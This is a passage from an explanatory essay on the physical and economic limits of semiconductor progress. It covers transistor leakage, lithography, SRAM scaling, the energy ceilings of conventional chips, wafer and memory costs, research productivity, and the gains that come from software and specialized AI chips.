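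A short channel also leaks because the drain is so close to the source that the drain's electric field competes with the gate's. Surrounding more of the channel with the gate greatly reduces this leakage, so in the 2010s manufacturers stood the channel on edge as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older flat transistors, the number on an H100, could leak 520 watts, about three quarters of that chip's power budget. The same number of fin transistors with the lowest reported leakage would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

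Fins have since reached their limits too. TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had made the fins as tall as it could and cut the number per transistor to one. A shorter gate would have lost control of the channel. TSMC therefore moved to gate-all-around transistors at its 2 nm node. In these, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides.

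### Wires and backside power

Shrinking has never sped up wires the way it sped up transistors. If a wire becomes 1.4 times shorter, narrower and thinner, its resistance rises 1.4-fold, because its cross-sectional area halves while its length falls only 1.4-fold. Its capacitance falls 1.4-fold, and since signal delay depends on the product of resistance and capacitance, the delay stays the same while the transistors get faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip gets narrower and thinner but not shorter, so its delay doubles.

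Wires also use much of the energy. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, according to Ho and colleagues, and chips now contain kilometres of wire. On their rough figures, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes some 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

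Until recently, power and signal wires shared the same crowded layers above the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power wires below the transistors, where they can be thicker and so lose less voltage, and leaves more room above for signal wires. Intel introduced it together with gate-all-around transistors in its 18A process. *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* (van Gerven, 2025) reports the gains from that process. TSMC's version comes with its A16 process. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) compares A16 with N2P, an improved 2 nm process, and lists it for volume production in the last quarter of 2026. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (Lapedus) is the source of the figures for TSMC's move from 3 nm to 2 nm.

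| Change of process | Gain in density | Gain in speed | Or power saved at the old speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generation of Dennard scaling | 100% | 40%, at half the power per transistor | 64% | Calculation above |
| TSMC 3 nm to 2 nm | Over 15% | 15% | 30% | Lapedus |
| TSMC N2P to A16 | 8–10% | 8–10% | 15–20% | VLSI Symposium |
| Intel 3 to Intel 18A | Over 30% | 18–25% | 36% | van Gerven |

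These are the manufacturers' own figures. The speed gain and the power saving are alternatives, whereas Dennard scaling provided both at once. The step from N2P to A16 is smaller than a full generation, but at 15 percent a step, density takes five steps to double instead of one.

Fins and surrounding gates also leave the 60-millivolt limit in place, though they bring real transistors closer to it. In research that IBM presented in 2026, experimental transistors needed about 70 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, so a perfect one would need only a seventh less voltage. Taylor argued in 2012 that new transistor shapes and materials bring one-time improvements, because in any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier, electrons still cross it by thermal energy. Taylor was right about the physics, but the industry has found a new one-time improvement every few years since.

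### Variation and lithography

A very small channel contains so few impurity atoms, which give silicon its electrical properties, that their number differs noticeably from one transistor to the next, and so does the threshold voltage. These differences increase total leakage because a transistor's leakage rises exponentially as its threshold falls. If half the transistors on a chip have thresholds 60 millivolts too low and the other half 60 millivolts too high, the average threshold is exactly right, but the chip leaks five times as much as it should. The transistors with high thresholds are also slower, so the supply voltage has to be high enough for them to finish on time. Horowitz and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can test each chip and adjust its voltage, which removes at least half of the energy penalty when all the chip's transistors are off in the same direction. This does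 not correct differences between transistors on the same chip, because the manufacturer cannot adjust billions of them individually.

Manufacturers also have to print the pattern. They project light from a patterned mask onto the wafer, and the wavelength limits how fine the lines can be. The smallest pitch, meaning the width of one line plus the gap beside it, that a single exposure can print is

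$$p_{\min} = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the usual aperture of 0.33, the smallest pitch is about 20 nanometres. The finest wires in N3E, the main version of TSMC's "3 nm" process, were already close to that limit, with a pitch of 23 nanometres according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*. Newer machines with an aperture of 0.55 lower the limit to about 12 nanometres. Manufacturers can also achieve a finer pitch by printing a layer in several passes, at extra cost.

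The gates in the same process are 48 nanometres apart, which is more than two hundred times the width of a silicon atom. Leakage, wiring and variation limit manufacturers today at sizes much larger than an atom, although transistors are often said to be about to reach atomic size. Predicted minimum sizes have also been unreliable. Engineers once believed that physics ruled out gates shorter than 5 nanometres in conventional semiconductors, but in 2016 researchers at Berkeley Lab used a different material to build a working transistor with a 1-nanometre gate. Making billions of such devices reliably in a factory is much harder than making one in a laboratory. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projected that the distance between gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

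### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

These limits have affected SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip, the most. SRAM holds the data the processor is about to use, so the processor needs to fetch data from separate memory chips less often, which takes more time and energy. Each bit normally takes six transistors, which are among the smallest on the chip and have to match closely, so random variation affects them badly.

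WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that SRAM cells took up 0.021 square micrometres in N3E, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process, the same as in its 5 nm process. A less widely used version of the 3 nm process made them 5 percent smaller. TSMC put the gain in transistor density for whole chips at 1.6 to 1.7 times, but chips with a lot of memory gain much less. WikiChip Fuse gave the example of a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. It would measure 56 square millimetres at 5 nm and 44 at 3 nm, only about a fifth smaller, and memory would take up nearly 30 percent of the area at 3 nm, up from 18 percent at 16 nm.

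The density of TSMC's SRAM rose again at 2 nm, by about 12 percent, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, and IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported the same density for Intel's 18A. But the memory cell still measured 0.021 square micrometres. (Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had earlier given 0.0175, but the larger figure comes from the conference where TSMC presented the design in detail.) Lapedus explains that TSMC saved the space by shrinking the circuits around the cells. It can't repeat this for long, because even with no supporting circuits, cells of that size could hold at most 47.6 megabits per square millimetre, only 25 percent more than today. Further progress needs a smaller cell, which stacked transistors may eventually provide.

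### Landauer's limit

However well engineers build a conventional chip, thermodynamics sets a minimum to the energy it uses. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one of them whatever it was before. That lowers the entropy of the bit by $k \ln 2$, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

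$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2 = (1.38\times10^{-23})(300)(0.693) \approx 2.9\times10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

Ho and colleagues estimate that switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-13}$ joules, at least 35,000 times the limit.

Most of that gap cannot be closed, because a chip also has to be reliable. Thermal noise can flip a bit, and in a simple model the chance of this at each switch is about $e^{-E/kT}$, where $E$ is the energy of the barrier protecting the bit. A processor with 80 billion transistors and a clock of nearly 2 gigahertz has roughly $10^{20}$ opportunities for such an error each second. It would make hundreds of errors every second with a barrier of $40\,kT$, but only one every two weeks with a barrier of $60\,kT$, or $2.5\times10^{-19}$ joules. Reliability therefore raises the practical minimum to nearly a hundred times Landauer's figure. Landauer's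 limit does not apply to computers that avoid erasing information, but conventional chips erase it constantly.

### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues estimated how far conventional chips can go. They assumed digital circuits that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. The energy of one arithmetic operation then has two main parts:

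$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L\,L\,N\,V^2$$

$Q_S$ is the energy lost per transistor switch and $N_T$ is the number of switches per operation. In the second part, for the wires, $C_L$ is the capacitance per unit length, $L$ is the average wire length, $N$ is the number of wires charged per operation and $V$ is the voltage. They left out leakage, which they found to be negligible in most cases.

They gave each quantity a range. A minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation, so the range for $N_T$ starts at 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000. They chose a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage. Transistors can in theory switch at 36 millivolts, but the current would then be only about four times higher when they are on than when they are off, too small a difference for complex circuits to work reliably. They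 then repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the result each time.

The central estimate of the ceiling was $4.7\times10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for the H100's more precise arithmetic. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, conventional chips would reach the central estimate around 2044, with a range of about 2037 to 2050. Even at the central estimate, each operation would use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit, mostly because it has to charge hundreds of wires.

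The central estimate also assumes that engineers will do much better than the industry expected. The 2022 roadmap projected a supply of 0.6 volts, gates 38 nanometres apart and no reduction in the capacitance of wires. With those values and a mid-range 300 wires per operation, the formula gives only about an elevenfold improvement. Most of the 200-fold gain therefore depends on much lower voltages and much shorter wires, the two things that have been hardest to achieve since 2005.

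Nvidia rates its newer 1.4-kilowatt Blackwell Ultra chip at about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or roughly $10^{13}$ per joule, which is less than 1/400 of the central estimate. The gap is wider than for the H100 because Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, and real chips save less than that. Better chip designs could recover some of the difference without better transistors.

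The ceiling also limits price-performance, because users must pay for electricity even if the hardware is free. Ho and colleagues estimate that running a $30,000 H100 constantly for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. Free chips of the same efficiency would make computing about eleven times cheaper. Any further fall in cost would require cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

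## Economic limits on chip progress

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip like the H100, so cheaper computing depends mainly on cheaper chips. For decades each new manufacturing process lowered the cost of a transistor, but that cost can stop falling even while transistors keep shrinking.

### How cost per transistor follows from wafer cost

Cost per transistor depends on the cost of processing a wafer ($W$), the wafer's area ($A$), the transistor density ($D$) and the yield ($Y$), which is the share of the wafer that ends up as working chips:

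$$c = \frac{W}{A\,D\,Y}$$

A new process makes transistors cheaper only if density times yield rises by a larger factor than the cost of the wafer. Simon-Kucher's *The end of automatic cost decline*, an article by a pricing consultancy, puts a TSMC wafer at roughly $20,000 for the 3 nm process and projects about $30,000 for 2 nm. TSMC says only that density rises by over 15 percent. If it rises by a fifth and the yield stays the same, then

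$$\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}}} = \frac{30{,}000 / 20{,}000}{1.2} = 1.25$$

If a wafer costs 50 percent more to make but holds only 20 percent more transistors, each transistor costs 25 percent more. Density would have to rise by 50 percent to keep the cost per transistor constant. If the yield, the share of chips that work, also fell from 80 to 70 percent, the cost per working transistor would rise by 43 percent.

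These wafer prices are estimates. Sims, in *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*, traces the $20,000 figure to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication. The prices also include the manufacturer's profit, so they are only a rough guide to production cost. Shilov (2026), in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*, reports that Rapidus, a new Japanese chip maker, plans to charge about $20,000 for a 2 nm-class wafer in 2027. At that price, the same gain in density would make transistors a sixth cheaper. Rapidus may be accepting losses to win its first customers, but the gap between its price and TSMC's is large enough to determine whether transistors get cheaper.

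### Why wafers used to stay cheap

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new manufacturing process arrived about every three years and halved the area of a transistor. The cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon rose only slowly over that period, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), because occasional moves to larger wafers partly offset the cost that each new process added. With that cost roughly constant, halving the area every three years lowered the cost of a transistor by 21 percent a year. When new processes began to arrive every two years, the annual decline increased to almost 30 percent.

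Manufacturers last moved to larger wafers around 2002, when they adopted a diameter of 300 millimetres. Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, to arrive with its 22 nm process. That process came in 2012 without them, and by 2020 Flamm considered even a later introduction highly uncertain.

According to figures Intel gave its investors in 2015, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 2.5-fold between the 130 nm process of 2002 and the 14 nm process of 2014. Transistors shrank so much that the cost of each one fell to 11 percent of its earlier level, a drop of about 17 percent a year. But the increase in processing cost from one process to the next grew from 9 percent at the first step to 29 percent at the last.

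According to Hutcheson in *Moore's Law broken?*, Moore said in the 1990s that his law would fail if the cost per unit of area rose by more than 30 percent. If he meant the increase from one process to the next, Intel's 14 nm process stayed just within that limit, and a 50 percent rise from $20,000 to $30,000 would far exceed it.

Hutcheson also argues that inflation alone can now break Moore's law. Inflation of 4 percent a year raises costs by 8.2 percent over two years, so if density grows by only 7 percent, the cost per transistor rises in current dollars. In constant dollars, however, it would still fall by about 7 percent. His stronger argument is that new processes also need more steps, which raises their cost faster than general inflation.

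### When the fall stopped

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a chip technology company, said that the cost of 100 million logic gates had reached its lowest point at 28 nm. Sims reports that in 2023 Milind Shah, who runs chip packaging at Google, supported this with a chart in which the cost had stayed flat since then. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives a similar date, around 2012, based on a chart from a Qualcomm presentation. Qualcomm designs chips and pays foundries (contract manufacturers) to make them. Flamm lists it with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the companies that complained publicly about foundry costs in those years.

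Customers have a reason to complain about prices, but Nvidia and AMD also acted on their complaints. They skipped the 20 nm generation and kept making graphics chips at 28 nm for five years.

Intel's figures show that the cost per transistor kept falling and was about 39 percent lower at 14 nm than at 22 nm. But Intel was trying to reassure investors, and Flamm finds it puzzling that the reported area per transistor shrank by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations. He suspects that Intel used a trend line instead of measurements.

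Both sides may still have been broadly right. Flamm notes that the customers' charts probably include the cost of designing a chip and making its masks, which a manufacturer's processing costs leave out. The research firm Gartner estimated that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm and $270 million at 14 to 16 nm. A $270 million design adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if it is spread over 100 million phones, but $270 if it is spread over a million industrial controllers. Transistors could therefore stop getting cheaper for small customers years before they did for the largest.

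Market prices offer another check on chip costs, because competition should pass lower costs on to buyers. Flamm gathered several chip price indexes, and in all of them the decline in prices slowed.

| Product and index | Earlier change per year | Later change per year |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, Korean export prices | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) |
| Flash memory, Korean export prices | −27% (2005–2011) | −13% (2011–2016) |
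| Microprocessors, US producer prices | −51% (1995–1999) | −3% (2011–2015) |
| Foundry wafers, adjusted for quality | −16% (2005) | −8% (2010) |

Three other economists, David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, argue that the official price statistics for microprocessors are misleading, as Postrel explains. The government's index follows the list price of each model over time and treats every new model as a separate item. If Intel releases a much better chip at the old price and leaves its older models' prices alone, the index records no change, although buyers get more for their money. Byrne and his colleagues adjusted prices for performance on standard benchmark programs and found that the adjusted prices had fallen as fast as ever.

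Flamm replies that benchmark scores alone are a poor measure of quality, because features such as extra processor cores also affect what a chip costs to make. He simulated a market in which the true price fell by $10, and a model that used only speed estimated a fall of $75. His own index, which includes a dozen features, shows the same slowdown as the official index. He also found no sign that Intel's list prices had drifted away from retail prices after 2006, but his retail data end in 2010, so they cannot rule out a later change. Flamm's argument is stronger, and the memory prices, which don't depend on Intel's price lists, also support his conclusion.

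*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) makes the most detailed claim about the newest processes. Bajarin, a technology analyst, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm process and will cost about $11 at A16, with a range from the high single digits to the low teens. In his account, the cost had been flat for years before it began to rise clearly at 2 nm. His model is proprietary, and he is more confident that costs are rising than he is of the exact figures.

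His other figures support that caution. He estimates that the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16, or 1.75 to 1.9 times as much. Over the same generations, TSMC's figures imply that transistor density rose by a factor of 1.6 for chips with a lot of memory and by up to 2.1 for others. Higher factory costs alone would therefore leave the cost per transistor roughly flat. For it to double, the cost of working silicon would have to more than triple, and most of that increase would have to come from lower yields, other production costs or larger profits for TSMC. There is strong evidence that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, but weaker evidence that they now cost more to make. Whether their cost has doubled depends on figures that only TSMC knows.

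### Factories and the firms that can afford them

A factory for the most advanced chips costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Simon-Kucher, more than twice as much as one for 14 nm chips in the 2010s. Much of the money goes toward machines. A standard extreme ultraviolet lithography system costs about $220 million, and a newer High-NA system, which has a wider aperture, costs around $380 million.

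A factory has to run nearly full to justify such costs. Writing off Bajarin's $16 billion over five years of full production costs about $5,300 per wafer, and the equivalent at 2 nm is $9,300 to $10,000. Running at half production doubles the cost per wafer. Only a company with very large sales can keep such a factory busy. The number of companies at the leading edge fell from about a dozen in 2000 to six in 2010 and three in 2026.

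With so few sellers, prices can rise faster than costs. Moving from 5 nm to 2 nm adds $4,000 to $4,700 per wafer in factory construction costs, less than half of the reported $10,000 price increase from 3 nm to 2 nm alone. Demand for AI chips has given TSMC and Samsung more power over prices, according to *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the increase also covers TSMC's older processes. A company spokesperson called the decision "not opportunistic", and wages or overseas factories may account for some of the increase. But the difficulty of shrinking transistors cannot explain a higher price for a process that TSMC finished developing years ago.

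TSMC depends on ASML, the Dutch company that makes every extreme ultraviolet machine. ASML plans to raise the price of its standard models, according to Shilov (2026) in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*.

Cost also affects when manufacturers adopt new machines. A High-NA machine costs about 1.7 times as much as a standard one, so if both handle the same number of wafers per hour, a High-NA exposure saves money only where it replaces at least two standard ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, TSMC has found ways to keep improving its processes without the new machines and will not use them for volume production until 2030. Samsung is also moving more slowly than Intel. *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* (Chen, 2026) attributes this more to doubts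 about the financial return than to technical trouble.

High NA EUV machines work, and four customers were operating ten of them by September 2026, according to *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026). The physical limit on line width has moved further away, at least for TSMC, but the company has judged that printing lines near the new limit isn't yet worth the cost.

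### Memory prices and temporary scarcity

The price of memory has risen much faster than the price of wafers, for a different reason. A standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped grew only about 4 percent.

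The price rose fivefold in a year because demand from AI data centres far exceeded what existing memory factories could make, and buyers bid against each other. Production costs cannot explain the increase. The chip is the same product as before, and no manufacturing process becomes five times as expensive in a year. Higher costs would have left manufacturers' profits level or lower, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all reported record profits. Manufacturers are also restricting shipments. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 percent less over the following two to three quarters.

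High profits normally pay for new factories, which then bring prices down, but this may take years. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects quarterly DRAM price increases to shrink during 2027 from 5–10 percent to 0–5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded over the year, these increases would leave DRAM prices 8 to 31 percent higher than at the end of 2026.

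Even a temporary shortage can slow the growth of computing. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when their total capital spending is expected to rise by half. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go to processors, buildings and everything else besides memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on those other things.

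Memory also has a longer-lasting cost problem, which the shortage hides. In Flamm's data, DRAM prices had already stopped falling between 2011 and 2016. According to the Stanford review, DRAM and flash makers have had to build increasingly complex three-dimensional structures, so the cost of storing a bit has fallen only modestly. When the shortage ends, prices should fall from their 2026 peak, but there is little reason to expect them to resume falling by 30 or 40 percent a year.

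### More researchers for each doubling

Chip makers also have to pay for research, and each improvement has required more of it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Their method starts from an identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

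*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* takes the growth rate of chip density from Moore's law and estimates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research and development spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Since growth stayed roughly steady while this number rose 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports a decline of about 6.8 percent a year.

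At that rate, each two-year doubling takes about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. If the industry stopped adding researchers, each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the last, and after five doublings the doubling time would have grown from two years to four. The chip industry put in 18 times as much research and got the same growth rate, whereas in Kurzweil's second model growth speeds up in proportion to the resources people put in.

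Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that there is no reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Even if that took 25 times as many researchers, the multiple used in this criticism, each would add over a million times as much density as a researcher did in 1970. In this sense research has become far more productive, and "harder" is a misleading word. But the objection doesn't help anyone who forecasts exponential growth, because such a forecast depends on the effort that each doubling takes.

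The measure of research effort is also broad, because chip companies' research budgets pay for designing products, saving power and adding features as well as raising density. If the share spent on density has fallen, the true multiple is below 18, but it would have to be far below 18 to change the conclusion. Nintil adds that a later study applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews evidence from several other fields in which research effort has also had to keep rising.

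### When the market splits

Growing sales paid for the research that improved chips. The first buyers were a few users such as the military and the space programme, and each improvement attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that this cycle is now weakening because users no longer all buy the same kind of processor.

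A company can often get much faster computing from a specialized chip, a processor built for a narrow class of tasks. But the chip justifies its design cost only if it stays ahead of ordinary processors for long enough. On the benchmarks that Flamm analyzed, Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58 percent a year in the late 1990s and by 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. If a specialized chip is ten times faster than an ordinary one when it comes out, ordinary processors would catch up in five years at the earlier rate and almost fifteen at the later one. A specialized chip therefore pays off for many more users at the later rate.

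Users who switch to specialized chips no longer help pay for better general-purpose processors. Those processors then improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch. In their 2021 article *The Decline of Computers as General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth predict that computing will divide into a "fast lane" of applications with powerful chips of their own and a "slow lane" that depends on general-purpose processors. Work that is too varied for a specialized chip, or has too few users to pay for one, would be stuck in the slow lane. A 2021 MIT IDE publication with the same title adds that fields using separate chips will also benefit less from one another's advances.

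The argument is convincing for processor designs but weaker for manufacturing. Specialized chips and ordinary processors can come from the same factories, so a company that buys AI chips still helps pay for the next manufacturing process. Bajarin argues that AI is the first market large and urgent enough to absorb rising transistor costs, and that progress at the leading edge would have met a much harder limit without it. The cycle therefore continues, but it depends heavily on one group of buyers. If they cut their spending, the three remaining manufacturers would have trouble replacing it.

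### The industry roadmap

For about twenty years, a formal organization supported the feedback loop Mollick describes, in which firms made Moore's prediction come true by treating it as a goal. A new process needs new lithography machines, materials, design software and testing equipment, all from different companies. None of these is much use without the others, so a company that finishes early earns nothing until the rest catch up. With a shared timetable, each supplier knows when to be ready and can invest with less risk.

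According to Flamm, SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a shared timetable for new manufacturing processes in the early 1990s to bring them out faster. It later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered the whole industry. From the mid-1990s, new processes arrived every two years instead of every three. Flamm attributes the faster pace to this coordination, and the timing fits, although Intel was also hurrying to catch up with the memory makers in those years.

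The roadmap could speed up progress, but only while the work was feasible and companies wanted to pay for it. Intel and others reportedly withdrew around 2012, when the last official edition came out incomplete. Intel introduced its 14 nm process in 2014 and expected its next one no earlier than late 2019, about five years later. A successor roadmap still provides projections, including the modest ones for 2037, but with only three manufacturers left at the leading edge, much of the planning now happens between each of them and its suppliers.

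The end of the roadmap was probably more a result of the slowdown than its cause, since costs were already rising when companies left. It still matters for forecasting because the two-year cycle from 1995 to 2014 came partly from an agreement among many companies. Forecasters who extend that cycle assume that the agreement, or something equally effective, is still in place. The three-year cycle of the preceding decades is a safer guide to what the industry can do without such an agreement, although larger wafers were keeping costs down at the time.

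## The view that growth continues from other sources

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that computers can keep getting faster even if transistors hardly shrink. The "Top" refers to software, algorithms and processor design, the layers above the transistors. Proponents of the third view also expect growth from better AI algorithms and higher spending, but their case that the machines themselves will improve is based on gains at the Top and new ways to package chips.

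Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, divides the efficiency of AI computing, or the useful calculation per joule, into four factors:

$$E \approx E_{\text{silicon}} \cdot E_{\text{numerical}} \cdot E_{\text{architectural}} \cdot E_{\text{systems}}$$

The silicon factor covers transistors and memory, the numerical factor covers the precision of the numbers, and the architectural factor covers methods that skip part of the work. The systems factor depends on how fully software uses the hardware. Because the factors multiply, efficiency can keep doubling after the silicon factor stalls, as long as the others compensate. But the other factors have limits too, since a number needs at least one bit and hardware utilization cannot exceed 100%.

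### Software: from six hours to under half a second

The main example in the 2020 article is a program that multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers. Tuned code ran 62,806 times faster than plain Python on the same machine, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) goes through an earlier version of the example step by step, ending with code that runs 53,292 times faster. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so the job takes about 137 billion operations. The machine has 18 cores and a theoretical peak of 836 billion operations per second, so it could finish in a sixth of a second, but the Python program takes almost six hours.

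| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimization | 55 | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.0 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Small blocks | 1.8 | 1.7 | 11,772 |
| Blocks within blocks | 1.3 | 1.4 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions, by compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
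| Vector instructions, by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, has to interpret each statement every time it runs. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions in advance, and Java translates the most heavily used parts while the program is running. Python also uses 24 bytes to store an integer when 4 would be enough, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog about processor design.

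The next gain comes from changing the order of the program's three nested loops, which does not affect the answer. A processor fetches data in 64-byte pieces, each holding eight of these numbers, and keeps recent pieces in a small, fast memory called a cache. The original loops run down the columns of one matrix, where neighbouring numbers lie far apart in memory, so the processor uses one number from each piece and often has to fetch the same piece again. The new order runs along the rows, so the processor uses all eight numbers in each piece it fetches.

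Splitting the work across 18 cores makes the program 18 times faster, a nearly perfect speedup that many programs cannot match. Leiserson then divides the matrices into small blocks. Computing one row of the answer takes 16.8 million memory accesses, while computing a 64-by-64 block, which holds as many numbers, takes only 528,000 because the processor reuses data it has already fetched. Dividing the blocks into still smaller ones makes good use of every level of cache. The first attempt was about 50 times slower than the previous version because the program spent most of its time calling itself. Stopping the division at 32-by-32 blocks fixed the problem. The last two steps use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, and the final one also includes several smaller improvements.

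The total gain is nearly 16 doublings, as much as Moore's law would deliver in 31 years. But the tuned program already reaches 42 percent of the machine's peak, so further tuning could make the same calculation at most 2.4 times faster. Part of the gain also depends on earlier progress in transistors, because a factor of about 59 came from using the extra cores and the vector circuits. The remaining factor of 900 came from removing waste.

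Few users start with code that inefficient. Intel's ready-made library multiplies the same matrices in 0.41 seconds, and people who multiply matrices regularly already use such a library. Leiserson also cautions in an interview with MIT CSAIL that most applications will not gain nearly as much.

Large gains still occur in commercial software. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investment firm's article, reports that an AMD chip running one AI model produced 192 tokens, or pieces of text, per second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. Three software changes accounted for the entire nineteenfold gain, so the February software was using about a twentieth of what the chip could do. Software that engineers have already tuned improves more slowly. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that new software made the company's A100 chips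 up to 2.5 times faster over about two and a half years.

### Why specialized chips are faster

An ordinary processor uses far more energy to manage its instructions than to calculate. By Dally's figures, one instruction takes about 250 picojoules, while adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.032. Most of the rest goes to fetching, decoding and scheduling the instruction.

A specialized chip reduces this overhead by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and to fetch its data. If the instruction does a single multiplication and addition, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, and overhead accounts for 95 percent of the energy. If it multiplies two small matrices, the arithmetic takes up to 160 picojoules, and the overhead falls to 16 percent.

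Matrix arithmetic also lets the chip reuse each number it fetches. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $2n^3$ operations on $2n^2$ input numbers, or $n$ operations per number. Reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules. If the processor then keeps the number nearby and works on blocks of 128 by 128, the energy for reading it comes to only 5 picojoules per operation.

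Low-precision numbers take up less memory, and multiplying them needs much less circuitry. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, a ratio of 15.5, which is close to the 16 expected from this rule. AI models tolerate low precision because they add up many products, so small rounding errors tend to cancel out.

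Google used all of these methods in its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google's engineers found that the chip was 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors on neural networks, according to *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019).

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

In 2012, Nvidia's K20X could perform 3.9 trillion operations per second on AI models. A decade later, the H100 could perform 4,000 trillion. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, calls this trend "Huang's law", after the company's chief executive. Dally divides the gain as follows.

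| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
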